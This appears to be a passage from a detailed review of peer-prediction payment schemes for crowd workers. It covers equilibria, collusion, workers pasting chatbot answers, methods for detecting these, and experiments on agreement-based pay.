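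Later designs avoided this problem. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016) credits Jurca and Faltings with a 2009 rule that compares each worker with three peers and removes the equilibria in which everyone gives a fixed answer. Waggoner and Chen's theorem implies that such a rule must still have an equilibrium in which workers answer at random. In *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal*, Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett (2016) observe that honesty is typically not the best-paid equilibrium, and show that when there are two possible signals, a slight change to the usual framework can generally make honesty pay more than any other equilibrium.

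A requester can't eliminate uninformative equilibria but can make them unattractive, for instance by subtracting from workers' scores the agreement that blind answers would produce. Paying for agreement alone, by contrast, makes these equilibria the most profitable outcome.

### Settling on an answer without talking

Workers can benefit from a well-paying equilibrium only if they coordinate on it. If half of the lazy workers always say "yes" and the other half always say "no", they lower each other's chances of a bonus. In the balanced photos example, with 90 percent accuracy, a cost of 2 cents and a bonus of 10 cents, looking then pays better than saying "yes" when more than 62.5 percent of the other workers look. If the lazy workers all say "yes", more than 85 percent of the others must look before looking pays better. Even an enormous bonus would not bring the threshold in that case below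 61 percent.

These shares matter if workers learn by experience and gradually move towards whatever has paid better. Shnayder, Frongillo and Parkes (2016) model workers this way in *Measuring Performance Of Peer Prediction Mechanisms Using Replicator Dynamics*, and judge a payment rule by how wide a range of starting points leads to honesty. According to *Informed Truthfulness*, they found that honesty is much more stable when it pays more than the other strategies. In the example, a group that starts with 80 percent of workers looking would drift towards "yes" if the lazy workers all say "yes", and towards honest work if they split evenly.

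Lazy workers can coordinate most easily when one answer stands out. If most photos on a website are harmless, "no weapon" is an obvious choice that also looks like good work. The layout of the form can also make one answer stand out. Waggoner and Chen point out that choosing (a) for every question may be easier than working out the honest answer. It is harder to guess what everyone else would click when each answer is correct about equally often and each worker sees the options in a different order.

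Chen and colleagues apply this idea to their method for ranking submissions. Reviewers who all listed the submissions in the order they appeared on the screen would agree perfectly without reading any of them. Showing each reviewer the submissions in a different random order prevents this. Chen and colleagues prove that if reviewers have no shared way of labelling the submissions, and the paper's other assumptions about reviewers hold, no other set of strategies pays more than honesty. The only one that pays as much is for every reviewer to reverse their honest ranking, which still requires reading the submissions.

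Shuffling only stops workers from coordinating on position. Reviewers could still rank submissions alphabetically by title. For annotators who compare answers written by language models, Chen and colleagues suggest rephrasing the answers as well as shuffling them. But a requester who asks whether a photo shows a weapon can't disguise which answer means "no weapon", so workers could still agree by always choosing it. Only experiments can show how often paid workers use such shortcuts.

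### Common words in the ESP game

Players of the ESP game had no short list of options to settle on, but they could still save effort by typing the most common words that fit the picture. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the ESP Game*, Jain and Parkes (2013) explain why this was the sensible way to play.

In the model, each picture has a list of relevant words, ordered from most to least common in English. A picture of a Victorian house might have "building" near the top and "Victorian house" much lower down. Each player first chooses how hard to think. A player who chooses low effort thinks of a fixed number of words from the common end of the list, while one who chooses high effort thinks of the same number from the whole list. Either way, common words are more likely to come to mind than rare ones. The player then decides what order to type the words in, and the first word that both players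 have typed becomes the label.

Jain and Parkes consider two kinds of preferences. Players with **match-early preferences** want to match as quickly as possible and don't care on which word. These preferences fit the original game, in which every match earned the same points and players had limited time. Players with **rare-words preferences** would rather match on a rarer word and don't mind how long it takes.

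If both players have match-early preferences, choosing low effort and typing their words from most common to rarest is an equilibrium. A partner who plays this way will probably begin with a very common word, so a player has the best chance of an immediate match by starting with their own most common word. The same argument applies to the second word, and so on. Low effort helps because it replaces rare words with common ones, which the partner is more likely to have thought of.

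The result doesn't depend on players being lazy, because Jain and Parkes attach no penalty to high effort. A player who enjoys thinking of unusual words would still score better without them. The result also holds for any set of word frequencies, except when all words are equally common. Low effort remains the best reply even if the partner has chosen high effort and types common words first.

The order of play reverses when players prefer to match on rare words. If both players choose the same effort, typing the rarest words first is an equilibrium, and neither would want to change their order even after seeing the other's list. When speed doesn't matter, a player loses nothing by trying a rare word first, since they can still type "building" later.

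More conditions are needed for players to choose high effort as well. Jain and Parkes assume that word frequencies follow Zipf's law, as they roughly do in English: the second most common word occurs about half as often as the first, the third about a third as often, and so on. High effort is then an equilibrium if, with each step to a rarer word, the points either rise by a fixed amount or at least double.

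To set these points, a designer would have to know which words are relevant to a picture, but the purpose of the game is to find that out. Jain and Parkes suggest giving provisional points and correcting them once more people have played. The designer would also have to relax the time limit, or speed would matter again. Jain and Parkes's model has no taboo words, which their 2008 paper, *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Games with a Purpose*, had named as an important subject for future work.

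### A program that never saw the picture

The ESP game's taboo words revealed a lot about the picture. In *Rethinking the ESP Game*, Weber, Robertson and Vojnovic (2009) built a program that played Google's version of the game with only the taboo words as input. It had learned from earlier labels which words tend to follow which others. If "car" and "suv" were taboo, it typed "wheels", "vehicle" and "truck". The researchers slowed its typing to make it seem more human.

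In a test of 205 games, the program matched its human partner on 69 percent of 1,335 pictures. On the 1,105 pictures that had at least one taboo word, it matched on 81 percent. These figures imply that it matched on only about one in ten of the remaining 230, where it had no clues and could only try generally common words. The matching word was usually the second or third that the human had typed, so the matches were not flukes on strange words.

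Unlike people who all type "a", the program's human partners were looking at the pictures, and Weber and colleagues stress that none of the labels were wrong. The program earned its points by predicting what honest people would type, much like a worker who always says "yes" when 90 percent of the answers are "yes". But a label that a program can predict from the existing ones adds little information. Of 496 pictures labelled "guy", 81 percent were also labelled "man", and more than a tenth of all taboo words were colours.

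Google had already tried to encourage specific labels by awarding 50 to 150 points per match, with more for specific labels. This hardly changed the best strategy. When the program was set to maximize points instead of matches, it chose the same first word in 95 percent of cases.

Weber and colleagues propose basing the points on how surprising a word is, given the picture's existing labels. "Red" would earn few points for a picture labeled "sunset" and "sky", and more for one labeled "face" and "nose". A word that the program gives probability P would earn points in proportion to −log₂ P. If a word with probability 1/2 earns 1 point, a word with probability 1/64 earns 6.

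That would discourage the most obvious words, but it might not produce very specific ones. If P were also the player's real chance of a match, words with a probability of about 37 percent would have the highest expected score. The 1-in-64 word would earn less than a fifth as much on average. Weber and colleagues also suggest a delay before common words count, so that "frigate bird" could match at once but "black" only after ten seconds. They left it to future studies to test these ideas on players.

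### Penalties for disagreement

A bonus for matching also attracts people who don't intend to look at the photos. If the two answers are equally common and the bonus is 10 cents, a worker who guesses earns 5 cents a photo on average. According to Liu and Chen, Witkowski and colleagues addressed this problem in *Dwelling on the Negative* (2013) by designing payments for agreement under which only workers above a certain level of accuracy take part and make an effort.

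Penalties can produce this effect. Suppose a match earns 5 cents, a mismatch costs 5 cents and there is no base payment. Guessers earn nothing on average. If the peers are honest and 90 percent accurate, a worker with the same accuracy earns an average of 3.2 cents, or 1.2 cents after the cost of looking. A worker who is 75 percent accurate breaks even, and anyone less accurate is better off not taking part. The difference between matching and not matching is still 10 cents, so workers who take part have the same incentive to look as before. The requester pays an average of 3.2 cents per answer instead of 8.2.

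But penalties expose careful workers to more risk. A worker with 90 percent accuracy loses 5 cents on 18 percent of the photos, often because the peer made the mistake. The requester also needs a way to collect the penalty, such as a deposit or a base payment that workers can lose. Workers who all say "yes" would each still collect 5 cents on every photo, because they never disagree.

### Learning what to pay

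All these calculations assume a known cost of effort, but in practice some workers are quicker and some photos are harder. Liu and Chen let the cost vary between workers and tasks. At any given bonus, workers look at the photo if their cost is below some threshold and otherwise answer carelessly. The threshold depends on what the others do, because careless peers are less likely to give the correct answer, which makes looking less rewarding. If the requester knows how costs are distributed, it can work out which bonus best balances accuracy and expense.

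For requesters who don't know the distribution of workers' effort costs, Liu and Chen propose learning it from the workers, who report before each task what the effort would cost them. The software picks a cut-off at random, and only workers who reported a cost below it can earn the bonus by agreeing. The rest receive a bonus by lottery, with odds that don't depend on their answers. The software calculates each worker's bonus from the costs that other workers reported, so nobody can directly raise their own bonus by exaggerating. Workers who exaggerate also risk missing the cut-off, while those who report too low a cost may earn a bonus that doesn't cover their effort. Liu and Chen prove that there is an approximate equilibrium in which workers report nearly their true costs.

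Over many tasks, the requester gradually switches from learning about costs to using what it has learned. Its total loss compared with always paying the best bonus grows roughly as T^(2/3), where T is the number of tasks. Apart from a slowly growing logarithmic factor, the average loss per task falls about tenfold for every thousandfold increase in tasks.

Liu and Chen acknowledge that their method doesn't prevent workers from colluding on an uninformative answer and earning more. They expect such collusion to be much harder to rule out when the same workers return repeatedly. The method also requires the requester to know how accurate workers are with and without effort. Liu and Chen suggest estimating this from how often answers match, but if all the workers had agreed to answer "yes", their answers would always match and the requester would conclude that they were never wrong.

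## Copying, collusion and shared sources of answers

Buying several answers to the same question only helps if the workers make their mistakes separately. Suppose five workers each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 70 percent of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 84 percent of the time. If all five copy from one source that is right 70 percent of the time, the majority is no more accurate than that source, even though the requester has paid for five answers.

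The case for trusting the majority goes back to a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. As Schoenebeck and Tao explain in *Wisdom of the Crowd Voting* (2021), if each voter has a better than one-half probability of picking the correct one of two alternatives, the majority becomes almost certain to be correct as the group grows, but if the probability is below one half, it becomes almost certain to be wrong. The theorem assumes that votes are independent, so copies of a vote add no evidence that the majority is correct.

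The next table shows what happens when only some of the five workers share a source. Each worker is right 70 percent of the time, and so is the source.

| Workers who share one source | Majority is right | Average agreement between two workers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 58% |
| Two | 78% | 62% |
| Three | 70% | 71% |
| Four | 70% | 83% |
| Five | 70% | 100% |

When three of five workers share a source of answers, they outvote the other two whenever the groups disagree, so careful work by those two can no longer change the result. Agreement keeps rising even though accuracy has fallen. Unanimous answers also become misleading. Five independent workers are unanimous on only 17 percent of tasks, but those answers are right almost 99 percent of the time. If all five copy, they agree on every task but are right only 70 percent of the time.

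### Copying from one member of a group

Friends can collude by having one of them do the tasks and send the answers to the rest. *Detecting Non-Adversarial Collusion in Crowdsourcing* (KhudaBukhsh, Carbonell and Jansen, 2014) uses a rare data set in which some people had confessed to this. The data came from a large e-commerce company and contained ratings from 1 to 10 by 123 people on 20 tasks. Of them, 36 admitted to colluding, in about six groups of 2 to 11 people. They typically changed the ratings slightly to hide the copying. For example, three members of one group gave 9, 8 and 8 on one task and 3, 2 and 3 on another.

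The share of copiers, almost 30 percent, is weak evidence of how common copying is, because the company released a part of its data with unusually many colluders and knew of no colluders in the rest of the same surveys.

KhudaBukhsh and colleagues wrote a program to detect copying without using any correct answers. It subtracts each task's average rating, so that two people don't look suspicious just because they both like a popular product. It then measures how closely each pair of raters' deviations from those averages match, and flags pairs above a fixed threshold. On the company's data, the program classified 93.5 percent of cases correctly. It found about 95 percent of the known colluders. Around one in seven of the people it flagged had not admitted to colluding, though some of them may have copied.

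Copying had also distorted the results, although the copiers had no interest in which products did well. On half the tasks, copying moved the average rating by at least 5 percent, and on one by 18 percent. When the researchers counted each group the program found as a single rater, the largest error fell to about 3 percent.

The method works because tastes differ. On questions with a correct answer, careful workers also give similar answers, and KhudaBukhsh and colleagues warn that their program may mistake them for colluders. Two workers who are each right 95 percent of the time on a yes-or-no question agree on about 90 percent of tasks without communicating. The requester can't look for identical wrong answers, as a teacher can to catch exam cheats, because the requester doesn't know which answers are wrong.

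*Incentivizing an Unknown Crowd* (2021) calls collusion impossible to detect without ground truth. This is true of yes-or-no labels in the extreme case, since five workers who copy perfectly can produce exactly the same data as five who are never wrong. The product ratings show that the claim is too strong for matters of taste.

### One person with several accounts

A worker who runs several accounts can coordinate their answers without anyone else's help. Computer scientists call this a Sybil attack. *Towards AI-Empowered Crowdsourcing* (2022), a survey of the field, describes an attacker whose accounts all give the same random answer to a task, so the requester may reject the honest workers instead of the attacker.

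Suppose one person controls three of the five accounts answering each task, and "yes" and "no" are equally likely to be correct. The three accounts give the same random answer, and the other two workers are honest and 90 percent accurate. Under the majority rule, the three accounts always earn the bonus, while the honest workers earn it only half the time. Under the peer rule, the three accounts earn it 75 percent of the time and the honest workers 58 percent.

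Pairing workers at random from a large pool reduces this advantage. If one person controls a tenth of the accounts, each of those accounts is paired with another of them only about a tenth of the time, and matches its peer on 55 percent of tasks. But on an open marketplace, workers choose their own tasks, so one person can send all their accounts to the same task.

The requester sees separate accounts, though they may share an internet address or a location. For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran the same short survey on Mechanical Turk and on Prolific, a platform used mainly by researchers. On Mechanical Turk, 41 percent of the 49 participants had closely related internet addresses, compared with none of the 50 on Prolific. Xu and Malkin say this may indicate coordination. It isn't proof, since people in one household or office can share an address. Checking addresses can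 also miss coordination, because a careful operator can hide a shared one.

### Code words and number codes

Strangers can also agree on a code with no direct way to communicate, as players of Google Image Labeler did. Google launched this version of the ESP game on 31 August 2006. Less than a month later, players were entering words unrelated to the pictures, such as "abrasives", "carcinoma", "congenita", "diphosphonate" and "forbearance".

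Players could see their partner's guesses, so someone who saw "carcinoma" in one game could try it with the next partner. Some players used these words for fun and higher scores. A list was probably more useful than a single code word, because a word that partners agreed on could become taboo for that picture.

Google filtered out the words by early February 2007, about five months after the launch. Odd words like "diphosphonate" are easy to spot because they rarely describe a photo and soon turn up on unrelated pictures. If the players had agreed on "man" or "sky", Google could not have filtered the words without losing good labels. Experienced players also had a more innocent code, typing "x" when a picture failed to load to avoid scoring zero.

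On a yes-or-no form, workers can use the task numbers to coordinate their answers. In an example from *Sequential Peer Prediction* (2016), they agree to give one answer to odd-numbered tasks and the other to even-numbered ones. Their answers agree perfectly but are still a believable mix, so a check for workers who always click the same button won't catch them. The paper's defence is to assign tasks at random, so that workers who share some tasks also receive different ones. This stops workers from coordinating by number if each worker sees different numbers but, as with shuffled submissions, they can still coordinate by the content of the tasks.

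### Habits that strangers share

Workers can find the same obvious shortcuts without communicating. Those who check comments for abuse may flag every comment with a swear word. Others click the first option, or repeat the answer that the requester accepted for a similar picture last time. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "cheap signal" for information that takes little effort to get and is strongly correlated between workers.

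A signal that takes little effort to check can be fairly accurate. Suppose the swear-word rule gives the right answer for 75 percent of comments, while people who read the comments are right 80 percent of the time and make independent mistakes. Two readers agree on 68 percent of comments, while two workers who follow the rule agree on all of them. The rule's labels also vary sensibly from one comment to the next, so the requester has no obvious reason to suspect that nobody read the comments.

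Inattention is common enough for such habits to matter. For *Understanding Malicious Behavior in Crowdsourcing Platforms*, Gadiraju, Kawase and colleagues (2015) paid 1,000 workers on CrowdFlower 20 cents each to complete a survey, and 432 failed at least one of two simple attention checks. The researchers had deliberately left some of the platform's quality controls off. They call these workers "untrustworthy" and reserve "malicious" for people with an ulterior motive, so the figure includes honest people who misread a question.

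Lazy workers lower agreement if they take different shortcuts. *Brexit Means Brexit* (2026) describes a project in which Mechanical Turk workers labelled Reddit posts by their attitude to Brexit. The researchers expected an agreement score of about 0.80, but the first two large batches scored 0.75 and 0.71. They found that several very active workers were not reading the posts and were labelling at random or following a fixed strategy. All of these workers had passed the entry requirements of 98 percent approval and at least 1,000 completed tasks. After the researchers removed them and had the posts labelled again, the scores rose to 0.87 and 0.91.

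Measuring agreement helped detect the lazy workers here because they had not settled on the same answer. Most posts took neither side, so if these workers had all chosen "neutral" every time, the two batches could have shown higher agreement than honest ones.

### Pasting from the same language model

Two workers who paste a question into the same chatbot can get matching answers without knowing of each other. Xu and Malkin asked survey participants whom they would most like to have dinner with. Of the 46 people they suspected of using a language model, 16 named a scientist, including six who chose Alan Turing. Only one of the other 153 did.

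The first estimates of how many crowd workers use language models date from 2023, when researchers asked Mechanical Turk workers to summarise medical abstracts and concluded that 33 to 46 percent had used one. Veselovsky, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, repeated the task with 161 workers on Prolific a few weeks later and estimated that about a third had. Summarising is tedious for people and easy for a model, so these figures don't apply to all crowd work. In a second experiment with 720 workers, asking them not to use a model and showing the text as an image reduced the estimated share from 28 to 16 percent. Summaries that the researchers attributed to a model kept more of the essential keywords than human ones and were more similar to each other.

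Later measurements differ greatly between platforms. In the summer of 2025, Xu and Malkin suspected 8 percent of participants on Prolific and 84 percent on Mechanical Turk of using a model. They counted people who copied questions and pasted in long answers, along with those who admitted using one. These figures are rough because each group had only about 50 people, and some of the admissions may have come from workers clicking at random. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* reports a similar figure for Prolific, where keystroke records from 928 participants indicated that about 9 percent had pasted or otherwise outsourced their answers. These participants were more than twice as likely as others to share a location with somebody else in the study.

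In *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues (2026) tested 5,200 respondents from ten platforms for programs that complete a whole survey without a person. They detected such programs in 11 to 16 percent of cases on Mechanical Turk and in at most 1 percent elsewhere, and most resembled old-fashioned scripts. Prolific paid for the study and employs two of its authors, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, which also quotes a critic who objects that outsiders can't check the detection tool.

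Low figures for AI use among crowd workers may not last. In *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026) had nine AI agents complete a survey that they had paid people 75 pence to take. One commercial model completed it for 4 cents, and three freely downloadable ones cost only the electricity, not counting hardware. No single check caught all nine, but written answers distinguished them from people much better than timing or ratings did.

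Requesters who buy labels can't check writing style, because a click on "yes" contains none, and typing records don't help if workers type nothing. They can only compare the pattern of answers across workers. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers, of whom 44 had noticed language-model use in their own crowdsourced data. About a third of those 44 named high similarity between workers as a sign of it, but agreement pay gives workers a bonus for that same similarity.

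### Looking for what the model can't supply

Zhang and colleagues propose that the requester also run the tasks through a language model and credit workers only for agreement that the model's answers don't explain. The requester groups the tasks by the model's answer. Within each group, software compares how often two workers' answers match on the same task with how often one worker's answer matches the other's answer to a different task.

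Suppose the model calls 40 comments toxic. Two workers who paste its answers match on every comment, but they would also match if the software compared their answers on different comments, so their score is zero. Now suppose two other workers read the comments and both consider the same 10 harmless. They also match on every comment, but only about 63 percent of the time when the software compares their answers on different comments. The difference shows that they have noticed something the model missed.

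To test this, the researchers took existing human labels for toxic comments and for preferences between chatbot answers, and replaced some of the workers with simulated cheaters. Some cheaters pasted answers from GPT-4, while others guessed or nearly always gave the most common label. The researchers then measured how often each method scored a randomly chosen original worker above a randomly chosen cheater, which would happen 50 percent of the time by chance. Plain agreement did so 60 to 80 percent of the time, depending on the data, and the new method 85 to 94 percent. In the worst tenth of trials, plain agreement usually scored below 50 percent, so it favoured the cheaters.

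Part of the improvement comes from comparing different tasks. Without a model, that comparison reached 84 percent on hateful comments, and the full method reached 85. The model's labels helped most with the preferences, raising the figure from 70 to 85 percent.

The cheaters in this test are simulated and make no attempt to hide, and the test treats all the original workers as honest. The method works best when the requester uses the same model as the cheaters. A worker who reads the comment and then blends their own opinion with the model's can still defeat the method. Zhang and colleagues add that if models become much better than people, whatever people still agree on beyond the model's answers may be shared mistakes.

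They found that, in the preference data, GPT-4's labels were more closely related to human labels than two experts' labels were to each other. Under plain agreement, a worker who pasted GPT-4's labels could therefore expect to look better than an expert, which explains why pasting pays so well.

### When agreement stops measuring quality

Researchers often report agreement with a statistic that corrects for chance, such as Krippendorff's alpha. Alpha is 1 minus the observed disagreement divided by the disagreement expected if the same labels were shuffled among the tasks. It is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for random answers. The correction removes only the agreement expected by chance, so agreement that comes from copying still raises alpha. If the five workers from the start of this section work independently, and "yes" and "no" are equally common, any two of them disagree on 42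 percent of tasks, compared with 50 percent by chance, so alpha is 0.16. If they all copy one source, alpha is 1, although the majority is right less often.

A good shared source can make the labels more accurate. If all five workers paste answers from the same model, and it is right 90 percent of the time, the majority is too, compared with 84 percent for independent workers. But the requester could have asked the model directly and paid once. Buying more answers from workers who use the same model won't correct its mistakes, and because the workers agree on every task, the requester can't use disagreement to find the tasks that need rechecking.

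Honest disagreement among workers can help to show which texts are hard to classify. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) recruited 165 crowd workers to label texts, some clear and some ambiguous. The workers disagreed more on texts that language models had also disagreed on, and on texts that other human coders had disagreed on. Their disagreement was informative even though the workers were less reliable than the models overall.

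Questions of judgement may have no wrong answers to correct. If a quarter of readers would find a joke insulting, there is a 76 percent chance that at least one of five independent readers will flag it. If all five instead paste their answers from a model that labels the joke harmless, nobody flags it, and the requester never learns that some readers would object.

*Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) found that language models agreed with each other more than human annotators did when labelling posts about American elections. The humans agreed less on subjective categories such as satire. The paper reasonably takes the models' agreement as a sign of stable labelling, but models trained on similar text may also make the same mistakes.

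The same loss can occur when workers use a model openly. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), annotators reviewed a model's suggested labels and often accepted them, so the labels for subjective questions moved towards the model's answers. A researcher who then tests the model against those labels will overestimate its accuracy, because some of the labels are the model's own answers.

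## What experiments with paid workers found

Paying workers for agreement improved their answers in some experiments and made the answers nearly useless in others. Much of this conflict comes from differences between the tasks, which ranged from finding a photo's location on a floor plan to telling an imaginary clown what candy the worker had received.

### Promising to pay for agreement

In *Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters* (2011), Shaw, Horton and Chen tested fourteen incentives on 2,055 workers, who each answered five questions that the researchers could mark. Workers in the control group scored 2.08 on average. A promised bonus for agreeing with other workers raised the average score by 0.34, a penalty for disagreeing by 0.46, and a bonus for being correct by only 0.14.

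These figures don't establish that agreement is a better incentive than accuracy. The gain of 0.34 was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of incentives they had tried. Without such a correction, a test of fourteen useless incentives has about an even chance of finding at least one that seems to work. The difference between the two bonuses' effects was even smaller, at 0.2.

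All workers received the maximum payment regardless of their answers, so the experiment measured how they reacted to a promise of payment. They answered five questions and were paid only afterward, so they had little chance to learn which answers paid best.

Paying for agreement had a clearer advantage in an experiment from April 2013. In *What Will Others Choose?*, Rao, Huang and Fu showed Mechanical Turk workers five photos taken inside a building. Workers dragged a pin on a floor plan to where they thought each photo had been taken. The easiest photo contained four landmarks shown on the plan, including an elevator and a restroom, and the hardest contained none. About half of the workers read that their pay depended on how close the pin was to the actual location. The others read the same instructions, except that their pay depended on how close the pin was to the majority of other workers'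 pins. Both groups also had to write an acceptable explanation of how they had found the location.

The workers who expected pay for matching the majority were consistently more accurate, and their pins lay closer together. Rao and colleagues say this kind of payment may have driven away people who didn't intend to try, or made workers think more about which spot others would choose. They can't tell from this experiment which explanation is right, so they suggest revealing the payment only after workers have accepted the task, and then counting how many leave.

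The experiment recruited 103 workers, and the analysis covered 84 of them, of whom 41 expected pay for correctness and 43 for agreement. It excluded the other 19 because they put a pin outside the building or gave almost the same answer to all five photos. Workers who wanted to agree without looking at the photos would always choose the same spot, and the filter removed anyone who did that, so the analysis could not have detected an uninformative equilibrium. But the filter probably didn't create the gap between the groups, since it removed slightly under a fifth of each.

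The evidence is also weaker than the statistics suggest. The test compared the two groups on each photo and treated the five results as independent. But each worker placed a pin for all five photos, so a group that happened to include a few better map readers would have done better on every photo.

On the hardest photo, the incentive also made a mistake more common. The photo showed a sign pointing towards an exit, and many workers put their pin on the sign because they thought it marked the exit itself. This was the most common answer in both groups, but a larger share of the workers who expected pay for agreement chose it. Rao and colleagues suspect that these workers expected others to notice the sign too. A requester who kept the most common answer would have been wrong with either group, but the higher agreement in the group with the incentive would have made the wrong answer look more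 reliable.

### Points for matching a partner

The ESP game rewarded agreement with points. In *Systematic Analysis of Output Agreement Games*, Huang and Fu (2012) tried to find out which parts of such a game matter. They recruited 150 Mechanical Turk workers, 30 for each version of the task, to rate 20 pairs of sentences for similarity in meaning on a scale from 0 to 5. Every worker earned 5 cents for the whole set, so matching somebody else's rating brought no extra money.

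| Version | Good ratings |
|---|---|
| Plain form | 59% |
| Feedback on how close the rating was to another worker's | 62% |
| Feedback and an apparent live partner | 64% |
| Feedback, points and a leaderboard | 69% |
| All of these | 68% |

Workers earned 5 points for matching their partner's rating exactly, and more for each further match in a row. They earned 2 points for a rating one step away and lost 5 for anything further away. Only the two versions with points did significantly better than the plain form. Huang and Fu introduced the points and the leaderboard together, so competition may explain part of the gain.

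Playing safe may explain another part. A rating counted as good if it was less than one step from a reference answer, which was the average of five earlier ratings. A worker who gave every pair a 3 would therefore get a good rating whenever the reference answer was between 2 and 4. The scoring made such middling answers attractive because it penalized large misses heavily.

Huang and Fu left out 5 of the 20 pairs because the most common rating among their 150 workers didn't match the reference answer. Paying for agreement should do the most harm on questions the crowd gets wrong, so leaving these pairs out could have made the game look better than it was. However, Huang and Fu report similar results with all 20 pairs.

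In every version with feedback, the software compared each rating with one recorded from an earlier worker, even when the partner appeared to be live. Some earlier workers were careless, but workers with a poor partner did about as well as those with a good one. Huang and Fu conclude that knowing about the evaluation was enough to make people try harder.

A 2013 follow-up by the two researchers supports this. Workers whom the system evaluated against their peers did even better than those it evaluated against known answers. Workers also improved when they merely heard that their answers would become a standard for judging later workers, with no evaluation of their own work. Agreement pay can't explain that improvement, and some gains attributed to it elsewhere may instead come from workers feeling that somebody will use their answers.

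The partner mattered more for enjoyment than for quality. Of the workers who used the plain form, 7 percent said they would love to do the task again without pay, compared with 37 percent of those who played the full game and 33 percent of those who had an apparent partner but no points.

In other designs, workers discuss the question before anyone compares their answers. Upchurch, Sedra and colleagues (2016), in *Interactive Consensus Agreement Games for Labeling Images*, asked small groups of workers to settle on a label, then chose the final label by agreement between several groups. This reduced labelling errors by 37.8 percent on two sets of images, at a cost of 10 or 17 cents per label. If independent workers mislabel 20 percent of the images, for example, that reduction would leave about 12 percent wrong.

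Upchurch and colleagues intend the method only for images that independent workers often get wrong, which keeps the total cost down. Members of a group can persuade each other of a wrong answer, but separate groups can still check each other's answers. The method changes both how workers reach an answer and what they have to match, so the 37.8 percent figure doesn't measure the effect of the incentive alone.

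### The Halloween candy game

None of these experiments gave the same workers many chances to learn what their partners would answer. *Trick or Treat* (Gao, Mao and colleagues, 2014) reported one that did, with 1,988 Mechanical Turk workers and 861 games, and its result was much less favourable.

The players are children trick-or-treating at a house, which is equally likely to be one of two types. At one type, 20 percent of the candies are M&M's, and at the other 70 percent are. The rest are gummy bears. Each child secretly receives one random candy. A clown then asks all the children what they got, and pays each child based on that child's claim and the others' claims. The children know the odds but not the type of house, so each child's own candy is a clue to what the others have.

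A player with M&M's can expect another player to have them 59 percent of the time, and for gummy bears the figure is 66 percent. Both figures are above half, so honesty is an equilibrium if the clown simply pays for a match.

Groups of three played 20 rounds, and each player's claim was compared with that of another player chosen at random. Players couldn't talk to each other, but they saw a summary of the others' claims from earlier rounds. Each received 1 dollar for taking part and a bonus equal to their average earnings per round. Gao and colleagues tried two payment tables, one that paid the same for both kinds of match and one that paid more for one kind than the other.

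| Player's claim | Other player's claim | Unequal payments | Equal payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| M&M's | M&M's | $1.50 | $1.50 |
| Gummy bears | Gummy bears | $1.20 | $1.50 |
| M&M's | Gummy bears | $0.10 | $0.10 |
| Gummy bears | M&M's | $0.30 | $0.10 |

The equal payments follow the peer rule, with a base payment of 10 cents and a bonus of $1.40 for matching. If everyone is honest, players earn an average of 98 cents per round because their candies match 63 percent of the time, but if they all make the same claim, they earn $1.50 every round.

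With unequal payments, the share of games in which all three players always claimed M&M's rose from 8 percent at the start to about 46 percent at the end. A third of the players claimed M&M's throughout, whatever candy they had, and another third began doing so during the game. About 15 percent were honest in every round.

Gao and colleagues hoped that equal payments would make it harder for players to settle on one candy, since neither claim would pay more. More players started out honest, 32 percent compared with 16 percent, but 36 percent of the games still ended with everyone always claiming gummy bears. Gummy bears make up 55 percent of the candies, so honest players hear that claim slightly more often, and some players wrote afterwards that they had deliberately used this to coordinate.

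Next, the researchers designed two payment rules to discourage blind agreement. Players were in groups of four, and each one's pay depended on how many of the other three claimed M&M's.

| Others claiming M&M's | Unstable agreement: claim M&M's | Unstable agreement: claim gummy bears | Low-paid agreement: claim M&M's | Low-paid agreement: claim gummy bears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0.90 | $0.80 | $0.10 | $0.15 |
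| 1 | $0.10 | $1.50 | $0.10 | $0.90 |
| 2 | $1.50 | $0.10 | $1.50 | $0.15 |
| 3 | $0.80 | $0.90 | $0.15 | $0.10 |

Under the unstable version, four players who all claim M&M's earn 80 cents each, but any one of them can earn 90 by switching. Three players can still always claim one candy while the fourth always claims the other, but players did this in fewer than 5 percent of games. Under the low-paid version, players who all make the same claim earn only 15 cents each, while honest players earn an average of 50 cents if everyone is honest. Players settled on one candy in fewer than 2 percent of these games.

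No game under either payment reached the truthful equilibrium. With the unstable version, more than half of the players used a strategy close to making claims at random. Gao and colleagues think these players may have been unable to decide what to do with such a complicated table.

That count of zero understates how common honesty was, because a game counts as truthful only if all four players are honest at the same time. If each player independently had a 20 percent chance of being honest, all four would be honest in about one game in 600. The share of individual players who were honest is a better measure. Under the unstable version, 20 percent were honest throughout, as were 16 percent under the low-paid one.

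In a final version, players received 90 cents per round whatever they claimed, and two thirds were honest in every round. With unequal payments, the clown had paid players an average of $1.13 per round and learned much less. But the players with flat pay also played alone and saw nobody else's claims, so the experiment can't show how much of the difference came from the change in payment.

### Why the results conflict

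Honesty took no effort in the candy game because the candy appeared on the screen and the player only had to click on it. A flat fee gave players no reason to lie. Gao and colleagues suggest that payments based on other people's reports may be more useful when finding the truth takes effort.

Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, reviews studies of payments that don't require known answers, including an experiment by Baillon, Peker and van der Zee. Participants guessed which of two boxes of blue and yellow marbles was the "true" one. They could draw a marble from the true box as a clue if they completed an extra, unpaid task. People on a flat fee completed the fewest extra tasks, people paid for guessing the right box completed the most, and people whose pay depended on other participants' answers came in between. Lehmann infers from the results that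 the extra effort also led to better guesses.

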